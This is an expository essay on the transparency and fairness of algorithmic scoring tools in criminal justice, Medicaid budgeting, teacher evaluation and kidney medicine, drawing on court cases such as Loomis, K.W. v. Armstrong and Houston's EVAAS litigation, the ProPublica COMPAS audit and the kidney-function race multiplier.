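Judges in many states consult risk scores when setting the length of a sentence, as Humerick notes in *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020). In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report rated him high risk on three COMPAS scales, and the judge mentioned the scores before sentencing him to six years in prison.

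Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of his scores without knowing how COMPAS weighed the factors. Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores describe groups rather than individuals and take sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that he had seen the report, and that he could check his own answers and the public records behind the scores. It did not order Northpointe to disclose the weights. Judges could go on considering COMPAS scores, but could not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and had to explain what else supported the sentence. The court also ordered that every sentencing report with a COMPAS score carry five warnings:

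1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and determines the scores.
2. The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
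5. Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

Wisconsin could have dealt with the warnings about race and the missing local study without the formula, by comparing its own defendants' scores with their later records. Northpointe had advised agencies in 2012 that it was prudent to have a local validation ready in case of a court challenge.

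The warning about trade secrecy is harder to act on. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin et al., 2020) quotes commentary by the law professor Brandon Garrett, who pointed out that the court left judges free to discount the score even though they understood it no better than the defence did. For example, a judge who knows that a defendant has just finished drug treatment cannot tell how much to take off a score of 8 without knowing what went into it.

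### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica's reporters audited COMPAS without its weights. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), they explain that they chose Broward County, Florida, because it used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. The sheriff's records also included each person's race.

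ProPublica had data on the scores, later outcomes and a protected characteristic, as well as a legal right to demand public records, but it could not inspect or query the model. According to *Machine Bias*, Northpointe told ProPublica the basics of the formula shortly before publication but withheld the specific calculations.

To measure errors, the reporters used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The counts for Black and white defendants were as follows:

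| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who had a medium or high score, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had a low score, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Larson, Mattu and colleagues, the reporters who did the analysis, found a similar pattern for the violent score, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

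These figures describe the scores, not how judges used them, so the audit covered only part of the deployed system. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the Black defendants ProPublica counted as correctly predicted to reoffend would not have been arrested if they were white.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. Its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that the scores predicted equally well for both groups, and ProPublica's own counts give that claim considerable support. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The reporters also tested how often COMPAS correctly ranked one person's risk above another's, and it did so in 62.3% of pairs of Black defendants and 62.5% of pairs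 of white defendants.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), came to a similar view after reanalysing ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants. They found these rates of rearrest:

| COMPAS category | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Black and white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended at nearly the same rate. Among those with low scores, Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often, so the score, if anything, understated their risk relative to white defendants.

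Flores and colleagues also argued that Northpointe had designed the two recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica studied people awaiting trial. That criticism applies to Broward County rather than to the audit, because the county used those scales to score people awaiting trial. They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But when the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than when medium scores were included.

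Another critic found a mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had left out people without two full years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept many such people if they had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also made the scores look more reliable, since a larger share of people with high scores appeared to reoffend. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did, so neither depends on the relative size of the two groups.

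### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were dividing the same counts by different totals. ProPublica took everyone who did not reoffend and asked how many had a medium or high score. Northpointe took everyone with such a score and asked how many reoffended. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the answers depend on each other:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
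- p is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a medium or high score who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate.

The formula can be derived by counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN × (1 − FNR) of them are correctly given a medium or high score. For each of these correct predictions, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. If PPV is 60%, for example, there are 40 false predictions for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct predictions by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

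In Broward County, p was about 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. The unrounded figures give:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

If Northpointe had adjusted COMPAS until the positive predictive value (PPV) was exactly 60% and the false negative rate exactly 40% for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because the two groups' rates of reoffending differ. When those rates differ, no imperfect score can have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups. A county could make the false positive rates equal by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but the same label would then mean a different risk of reoffending for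 each group.

Different rates of reoffending explain only part of the gap. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, which is the product of the factors from the three columns. The first column, which reflects the rates of reoffending, contributes a factor of 1.63, the second 0.85 and the third 1.38. The third factor is above 1 because COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. A different cut-off or a more accurate score could have changed those percentages.

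This formula does not include the COMPAS weights, so knowing them would not have removed the conflict. It uses the arrest records as they are, and does not help decide which kind of error matters more to someone in jail before trial.

### The bend in the age curve

ProPublica also tested whether COMPAS scored otherwise similar people differently by race. The reporters fitted a logistic regression that used race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, current charge and later reoffending to predict whether a person got a medium or high score. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, and 77% more likely to get one on the scale for violent reoffending.

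This is a claim about the inside of the model, and the missing weights made it hard to check. A regression can separate the effect of race from that of age only if it models age correctly. The median age in the data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants.

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the effect of age from the published formula. Only the two age terms can lower a score, and the subscales can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The lowest possible score at any age should therefore belong to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has no points on any subscale. For that person, age and age at first arrest are equal, so the formula reduces to −(w₁ + w₂) × age. A plot of everyone's raw score against age should then have a straight lower edge.

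The edge fell more slowly at older ages. For the general score, it fell by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The change was sharper for the violent score, where the edge fell by 0.205 points per year below age 22 but only 0.026 above age 48. Roughly a hundred people with no known criminal history determined the edge for each score.

The bend matters for ProPublica's regression because the regression used only three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. On the reconstructed curve, the lowest general score falls by almost 0.9 points between 25 and 45, but the regression treats men of 26 and 44 as the same age. If the Black defendants within a group are younger on average, their age will raise their scores, and the regression will count some of the difference as an effect of race.

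ProPublica's critics also made an error when Rudin and colleagues wrote in a 2018 draft that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published results list three age groups, and the final paper corrected the mistake. Anyone could check ProPublica's analysis because it had released its data and code, but nobody outside COMPAS's developer and its clients could check COMPAS this way.

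The strength of the evidence for the bend depends on whether the data contain, at most ages, somebody with no points on any subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, but they had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on drugs. If almost every 18-year-old in the data lacked a steady job or a diploma, even the lowest scores at that age would include some points for work and education. The edge would then be too high among the young, and a linear formula could produce a bend. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and argue that the company's description would be misleading even so.

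### Two other reconstructions

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (2018), Stevenson and Slobogin had also tried to work out what drives the scores, but they used only linear models, which cannot capture a curved relationship. Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana and two co-authors used additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. The effect of age, for example, can take any shape, and a person can still read it off a graph. The team trained one additive model to imitate the COMPAS scores and another to predict actual reoffending, then compared the curves. Where the curves differ, COMPAS may be giving an input more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

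Rudin and colleagues thought Tan's group had probably chosen the right kind of model, but objected that it had to explain the scores using only the few facts in ProPublica's data. If young people are more often unemployed and the data omit employment, the age curve will absorb some of the effect of unemployment. Tan and colleagues had devised a test for missing inputs, which indicated that the data probably lacked some that COMPAS uses.

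Looking only at the lower edge reduces this problem, because the people on it should have no points for the missing answers. But it gives only the effect of age and leaves most of the formula unknown, whereas Tan's method gives a complete set of curves that may be wrong.

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of it. Adding race barely improved the predictions, as the typical error for the general score fell from 0.521 to 0.506 points with boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race among people of the same age and criminal history.

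That conclusion is more tentative than their criticism of the regression. Most of the remainder must have come from something they could not see, perhaps the answers about work and education, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. They had good grounds for saying that ProPublica had not shown an effect of race beyond age and criminal history, but they could not rule one out.

### The company answers

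The journal invited replies, and Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza answered for Northpointe. According to the rejoinder by Rudin and colleagues, Jackson and Mendoza called the guide's formula a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that explaining how the company transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. They described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs.

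This reply nearly confirmed the bend, because the lower edge need not be straight if the company transforms age before multiplying it by a weight. Rudin and colleagues responded that the supposedly informal description was an equation, and that practitioners and reporters could easily take it at face value, as Rudin's team had.

Some of Jackson and Mendoza's other objections were stronger. They said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the score and criminal history. So the paper's finding that criminal history matters little came at least partly from using the wrong input. Northpointe also objected to the figure of 137 variables, and Rudin and colleagues conceded in their rejoinder that the violent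 score uses no more than 26.

Northpointe accused its critics of conflating secrecy, interpretability and complexity. The accusation had some merit, since the paper calls COMPAS both complicated and proprietary and attributes its problems to both. But the distinction also counts against Northpointe, because if COMPAS is a small logistic regression, complexity did not justify keeping its workings from defendants.

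Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using COMPAS "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". If so, Broward County could have quickly settled the argument about the age curve, though defendants had no such access. By 2020, according to the rejoinder, the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

Sarah Desmarais, an invited commentator and psychologist who had reviewed risk tools used in the United States, doubted that COMPAS deserved so much attention, noting that there were many alternatives without its obvious flaws. Chouldechova, another invited commentator, doubted that a simple formula would do as much good as Rudin and colleagues hoped. She argued that when bias comes from unrepresentative data, a simple model may hide it just as well as a black box does. Rudin and colleagues answered that ProPublica might never have written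 its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history. This is speculation about the reporters' motives, and it doesn't answer Chouldechova's objection, because publishing the weight a model gives to prior arrests doesn't show whether police made those arrests evenhandedly.

### Three rules against 137 questions

ProPublica's counts show that COMPAS correctly predicted whether 4,716 of the 7,214 defendants (65%) would reoffend. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time.

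Elaine Angelino and colleagues developed CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the most accurate short list of rules. For the Broward data it produced a model that Rudin and colleagues print in one sentence. It predicts an arrest if any of these is true:

- The defendant is a man aged 19 or 20.
- The defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

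Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin and colleagues report that simple models of this sort predict as well as COMPAS. They don't recommend using this one, but anyone can see what is wrong with it. For example, it predicts that a man with no record will be arrested if he is 20 but not if he is 21.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with volunteers who had no training in criminal justice. The volunteers read seven facts about each defendant and guessed whether the person would reoffend. Criminal Legal News reports that they were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear formula using only age and number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

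Equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study was wrong to describe COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, since most of the items assess a person's needs, such as treatment, and do not enter the risk score. It also objected that the researchers had no independent sample to validate their results. The company is right about the inputs, but that does not change how often COMPAS was correct. A new sample also would not explain why untrained people did as well as COMPAS on this one. The evidence covers only one county and one definition of reoffending, but in that setting the extra questions and secret weights added little or no accuracy.

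Simple models also produced racial gaps. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Both gaps were smaller than those of COMPAS, but adding the number of prior offences to such a rule made it as unequal as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Because these models are public, people can argue directly about whether courts should hold youth and past arrests against a defendant, whereas with COMPAS they first had to argue about whether the score did so, and by how much.

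### Where the data ran out

Outside auditors could use the Broward records to measure how often COMPAS was wrong about each group and to show that far simpler rules could match it. They would have needed the weights and the answers that went into the score to determine how much any single answer counted, or whether the software had scored a particular person correctly.

Rudin and colleagues found people whose violence risk scores looked far too low. One person with a history of cocaine trafficking and of battering a pregnant woman received a 1, the lowest possible score. Another with 22 arrests and 40 charges on file also received a 1. Such low scores should hardly be possible under the published formula, because a violent record can only add points and only age subtracts them. Missing information about a person could explain a score that looks too high, but not one that looks too low.

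Someone may have typed in the wrong criminal history or left it out. The mistake could also be in the researchers' data. ProPublica had checked 400 of its cases and found errors in 3.75% of them, mostly because misspelled names and wrong birth dates had linked a score to the wrong record. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 defendants would have the wrong history. Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which explanation was correct, or even whether the scores were wrong.

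They argued that long questionnaires make such errors common, but they overstated the risk in saying that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form. At that rate, with 137 items and independent errors, about three-quarters of forms would have at least one mistake and about 40% two or more. For the 26 items that can affect the violent score, the chance of at least one mistake is about 23%. That is still a lot of people if the mistakes are large enough to change their category, which again depends on the weights.

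Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had denied him parole. He knew which answer was wrong, so he had the kind of access the Wisconsin court considered sufficient for Loomis. But he could not get the decision changed, because without the scoring formula he could not prove that the wrong answer had affected his score.

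## Simple formulas opened by courts or by publication, 1999 to 2022

In 2011, disabled people in Idaho, like Rodríguez, could not see the formula used in their cases. They sued, and a judge made the state hand over the formula, which was a sum in a spreadsheet. If outsiders can inspect simple models, that advantage should be clearest in cases like this one, where the formula was no longer secret.

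### Idaho's budget spreadsheet

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for help at home for some adults who would otherwise qualify for care in an institution. In Idaho, an assessor visits each participant with a developmental disability once a year, fills in a six-page inventory of needs and enters the answers into a computer. The software then sets a limit on what the participant can spend on care.

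The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. The software works as a scorecard in dollars, starting with a fixed amount, called the constant, and adding or subtracting money for each answer. One plaintiff, K.C., started the 2011–12 year with $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94, and then continued through the remaining answers.

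The state had changed the tool in July 2011. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Smith, 2015), the federal appeals court's opinion in the case, lists some of the changes: the weights were different, the line for needing help with mobility was gone, and the constant had dropped from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The lower constant did not necessarily mean lower budgets, because living situation was now a separate line that could add money back. But many budgets fell that autumn, and the state's letters gave only the new amount, not the reason for the cut.

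Richard Eppink, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, began hearing from people whose assistance had dropped by 20% or 30%. He told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that he asked the state how it had arrived at the figures and was told this was a trade secret. He sued in January 2012, about six months after the change. By his account, the judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks.

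### The records behind the formula

Once the lawyers had the formula, they could see which lines had changed and by how much. The worst faults were in the records the state had used to calculate the dollar amounts, and the lawyers needed hired experts and sworn testimony from officials to find those faults.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After the state removed plainly wrong records | about 2,200 |
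| After it removed those whose Medicaid number matched nobody | about 1,570 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

One of the rejected records listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The last 265 records dropped out because they lacked crucial assessment data, a problem the state did not discover at the time. The tool was therefore based on 21% of the original records. The judge put the loss at 66%, which is correct only if the count starts after the first round of deletions.

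The state replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. That many can be enough if the missing records are like the ones that remain. But the state's own analyst had found that the region around Caldwell was substantially under-represented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. So the losses were not random, although this alone does not show whether they raised or lowered budgets.

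State employees estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Staff could reconsider the tool's figure until the state abolished that process, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets had more reason to ask for this, so 62% is not an error rate for the whole programme. The state argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but that could be true even if hundreds of people had too little, and the state had never checked how many did.

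The state knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. A programme manager testified that the state had always intended to test the results, but that lawyers had advised it to stop any testing during the lawsuit. A bookkeeper could have checked the addition, but Eppink told Stanley that none of the officials he questioned under oath could explain how the assessment became a dollar figure, and that each one referred him to somebody else.

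In March 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's property, including benefits. The court gave the state 90 days to produce plans for better data, regular testing, and a competent person to help each participant appeal. The state also had to define "health and safety", the test for raising a budget, because no written rule explained what it meant.

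Another part of the order concerned a copyrighted booklet that assessors used to score people's abilities and behaviour. They copied points by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The scores were inputs to the formula, but disclosing the formula had not given participants full access to the booklet. They could look at the questions and their scores but not copy them, and the state kept the booklet out of appeal hearings to protect the publisher. The judge told the state to let participants use the relevant pages.

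Eppink estimated that testing the tool cost his side about $50,000. The judge ordered the state to pay $400,234 in legal fees for the first four years of the case. Under a partial settlement, the state agreed to let any member of the public inspect and copy the budget formula.

### A replacement with a secret manual

A later settlement required Idaho to build a new budget tool, and the state chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared it with two alternatives. In 2021 those lawyers asked for the user's manual, and the publisher, a professional association, refused to release it. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), nobody seems to have anticipated this problem when choosing the tool.

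The judge ruled that participants must be able to see the manual in some circumstances. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025 the judge held the state in contempt because it had delayed the new system on its own authority and missed a 2022 deadline, although he accepted that it had chosen the scale reasonably. Idaho was still using the old tool nine years after he had found it unconstitutional, although participants could keep an earlier budget if it was higher. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the search for a replacement as back to "square one".

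### Arkansas and the calculation done by hand

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government had approved its new care programme on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool.

The algorithm came from interRAI, an international network of health researchers. Assessors ask a long list of questions, of which about 60 affect the result. A flowchart sorts each person into a group, and the state decides how many hours each group gets. The algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages. Because hours are set by group, a score of three instead of four on a single item could reduce someone's allotment by dozens of hours a month.

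Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of home care a week to 32, a cut of 43%. The plaintiffs in a later state lawsuit alleged that their hours had also fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts.

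At first the people affected did not know that a formula existed. Nurses told them that the computer had made the decision. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, sued in federal court in 2016, when the formula had been in use for less than a year. It learned how the formula worked only through the case.

During a hearing, the Legal Aid lawyer Kevin De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had developed the algorithm, whether he could work out a person's group from her assessment. Fries did so for a plaintiff named Ethel Jacobs. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and promised to restore Jacobs's hours.

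This is strong evidence for the value of a simple model. Fries, its designer, repeated the calculation for one person, and the state conceded a specific mistake that same day. The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, though he did not consider it an error, since New York used the same version. The company's president did accept that it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. That mistake produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly reducing their hours.

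But only a lawsuit brought the formula, the answers and the designer together. People who appealed on their own had little chance of finding a coding fault. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds.

The federal judge criticized how the state had introduced the system, and Arkansas began telling people which of their answers had changed. The state lawsuit, *Ledgerwood*, began in January 2017 and challenged how the department had adopted its rule. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly.

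The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule, that legislators approved it the same week, and that a federal official told the state it could not go back to nurses' discretion. Griffen's order was about public notice, so a properly announced formula could have satisfied it even with the coding mistakes still in place.

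Arkansas used the algorithm until the end of 2018. The lawyer's account in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* describes the next system as less technically complex and says it found 30% of participants ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. A simpler formula can be easier to check and still take more care away from people, because the state chooses the thresholds and the hours.

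### Houston's teacher ratings

In Houston, the formula never became public. From 2011, the school district rated many of its teachers partly by their students' progress on standardised tests, using EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS. The scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% in 2014–15. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

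EVAAS estimates how much a teacher's students gained compared with the state average. It divides that estimate by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to get an index, which it sorts into one of five bands. If a teacher's students gain 3.0 points less than the average, a standard error of 1.51 gives an index of −1.99 and a rating of "below", while a standard error of 1.49 gives −2.01 and "well below". Houston treated teachers in the lowest band as ineffective, so a data-entry mistake that shifted the index by a few hundredths could determine whether a teacher fell in that band.

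Dividing one number by another is easy, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes several reasons why teachers could not check the numbers that went into the division:

- SAS kept its equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions secret, even from the district.
- Each score depended on the results of students across the state, and teachers could see at most some of their own students' results.
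- The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores.

The district did not check the scores either. It told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district at extra cost, which might change everyone else's rating.

The expert identified secrecy as the obstacle, but disclosure would not have made EVAAS a simple model. It uses the test histories of so many students that nobody could repeat the calculation by hand, and a teacher with the full code would still have needed everyone else's data. This problem can arise with ordinary statistics whenever one person's score depends on other people's records.

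Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014, about three years after the district adopted the system. Their strongest precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court ruled that the men had been denied due process because the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so they could not have them retested. The Houston judge asked for more than the Wisconsin court had in *Loomis*. He saw the same problem as in the drug-test case, because teachers had "no meaningful way" to make sure that their scores were correctly calculated, although a low score could end their careers.

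The judge let this claim proceed without making a final ruling on it. He dismissed the argument that the ratings were an irrational way to judge teachers, because one of the plaintiffs' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods. The surviving claim was about whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, and the case did not require anyone to decide whether the scores measured good teaching.

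The judge also declined to open the model. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled. The AFT, the national teachers' union, reports that Houston agreed to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 towards the legal costs. The opinion does not identify any wrongly calculated scores. Houston's case was weakened because nobody could check the scores for errors, whereas Idaho and Arkansas had to answer for specific errors.

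### Why these cases reached court

The people who sued in Idaho and Arkansas had an unusual advantage because they could compare a new figure with last year's and see that their care had shrunk while their needs had not. Someone applying for the first time has no earlier figure to compare. A formula that gives everyone too little from the start may never cause a sudden rise in complaints.

The plaintiffs also had a constitutional claim, which a person refused by a private lender would not have, because due process binds the government. Federal law lets judges order the losing side to pay legal fees in civil rights cases, but the ACLU, a legal aid office and a union with more than 6,100 members had to fund the litigation first. These cases show what a determined outsider can find in a simple formula, but not how often such formulas are wrong. Outsiders can also get access without suing, as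 journalists did when Rotterdam later released its welfare model to them.

Publication should remove much of this filter, because anyone can look at a published formula without suing.

### The published points of PATTERN

The First Step Act of 2018 lets federal prisoners earn credits towards earlier release or transfer by taking part in programmes. They can generally use the credits only if the government rates their risk of reoffending as minimum or low. The Act required the Justice Department to create the rating system and make it public. The department published the tool, PATTERN, in July 2019 and revised it before the Bureau of Prisons began using it in early 2020.

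PATTERN is a scorecard with separate versions for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. On the men's general scale, age and criminal history carry the most points:

| Age | Points | Criminal history points under the sentencing rules | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 0 | 0–1 | 0 |
| 51–60 | 7 | 2–3 | 8 |
| 41–50 | 14 | 4–6 | 16 |
| 30–40 | 21 | 7–9 | 24 |
| 26–29 | 28 | 10–12 | 32 |
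| Under 26 | 35 | Over 12 | 40 |

In the version adopted in 2022, a man with 40 to 54 points is medium risk and one with 6 to 39 is low risk. A 40-year-old man with a criminal history score of eight gets 21 points for his age and 24 for his criminal history. If his other items add up to zero, he has 45 points and cannot normally use his credits. When he turns 41, his total drops to 38 and he can use them.

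In December 2021, a review for the Justice Department reported mistakes in the tool's coding and scoring. The following month, NPR's Carrie Johnson reported that about 14,000 prisoners had been put in the wrong risk category. The tool's point values had been public for more than two years by then. A prisoner could use them to check the addition on his own scorecard, but the reviewers needed prison records and data on who had reoffended after release to test the scorecard itself.

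They also compared predictions with outcomes by race. The general scales predicted too much reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian people, while the violent scales predicted too little for some prisoners of colour. Race is not an item on the card, so nobody could have found these differences by looking at the points alone. The department then adopted a corrected version with new cut-offs and estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might qualify as minimum or low risk.

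The review happened because the Act required the department to revalidate PATTERN every year and to look for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. The government paid for the work. Publication let outsiders follow the argument, but people with the right data looked for mistakes because the law required the department to test the tool.

### The race multiplier in kidney tests

Kidney doctors had an even more visible formula and no such duty. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Measuring how fast they filter is laborious, so doctors usually estimate the rate from a blood test. Levey and colleagues (1999), in *A More Accurate Method to Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate from Serum Creatinine*, published an equation based on 1,628 patients with kidney disease:

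filtration rate = 170 × creatinine^(−0.999) × age^(−0.176) × urea nitrogen^(−0.170) × albumin^(0.318) × 0.762 if female × 1.180 if Black

The last term raised the estimate for every Black patient by 18%. It came from the data, in which Black participants had a higher measured rate on average than other participants with the same blood results, age and sex. The researchers suggested that a difference in average muscle mass explained this.

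For a man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, urea nitrogen of 45 and albumin of 4.0 grams per decilitre, the equation gives a filtration rate of 18.8 if he is not Black and 22.2 if he is. In the United States, adults can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their rate falls to 20, so this man qualifies only if he is not Black. Because the equation multiplies a Black patient's rate by 1.18, his unadjusted rate has to fall to 16.9 (20 / 1.18) before he qualifies. If it drops by two units a year, he starts building up waiting time about 18 months later than he would without the multiplier.

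No lawsuit was needed to reveal the race multiplier, because doctors could read it in a medical journal. Many laboratories also printed two results on the same report, one for African American patients and one for everyone else. A simpler version of the equation had a multiplier of about 1.21, and a widely used 2009 replacement had one of 1.159. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston stopped using race in its estimates in 2017, but most hospitals continued to use it.

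The kidney-function formula had been public for two decades, but researchers needed patient records to see how its race multiplier affected people. *Examining the Potential Impact of Race Multiplier Utilization in Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate Calculation on African-American Care Outcomes* (Ahmed et al., 2021) used records from a Boston-area hospital network. Without the multiplier, a third of the network's Black patients with kidney disease would have moved to a more severe stage. For 64 of them, the estimate would have fallen to 20 or below, and doctors had not referred any of the 64 for a transplant.

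Removing the multiplier corrected one error but introduced another. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker and colleagues, 2021) compared several equations with measured rates. The 2009 equation overestimated the rate in Black patients by a median of 3.7 units. When only its race term was deleted, it underestimated their rate by 7.1. A refitted equation without race was 3.6 too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others. An overestimate can delay a transplant, while an underestimate can lead doctors to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. The choice of equation also depends on whether a patient's race belongs in the calculation at all, which the measurements cannot settle.

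By 2020, medical students and doctors were campaigning against the multiplier. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) listed it alongside similar race adjustments in other branches of medicine. That year, the two main US kidney organisations, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, appointed a task force. It recommended the refitted equation in September 2021, 22 years after the multiplier was published. Hospitals, universities, research funders and the two societies paid to re-examine the multiplier.

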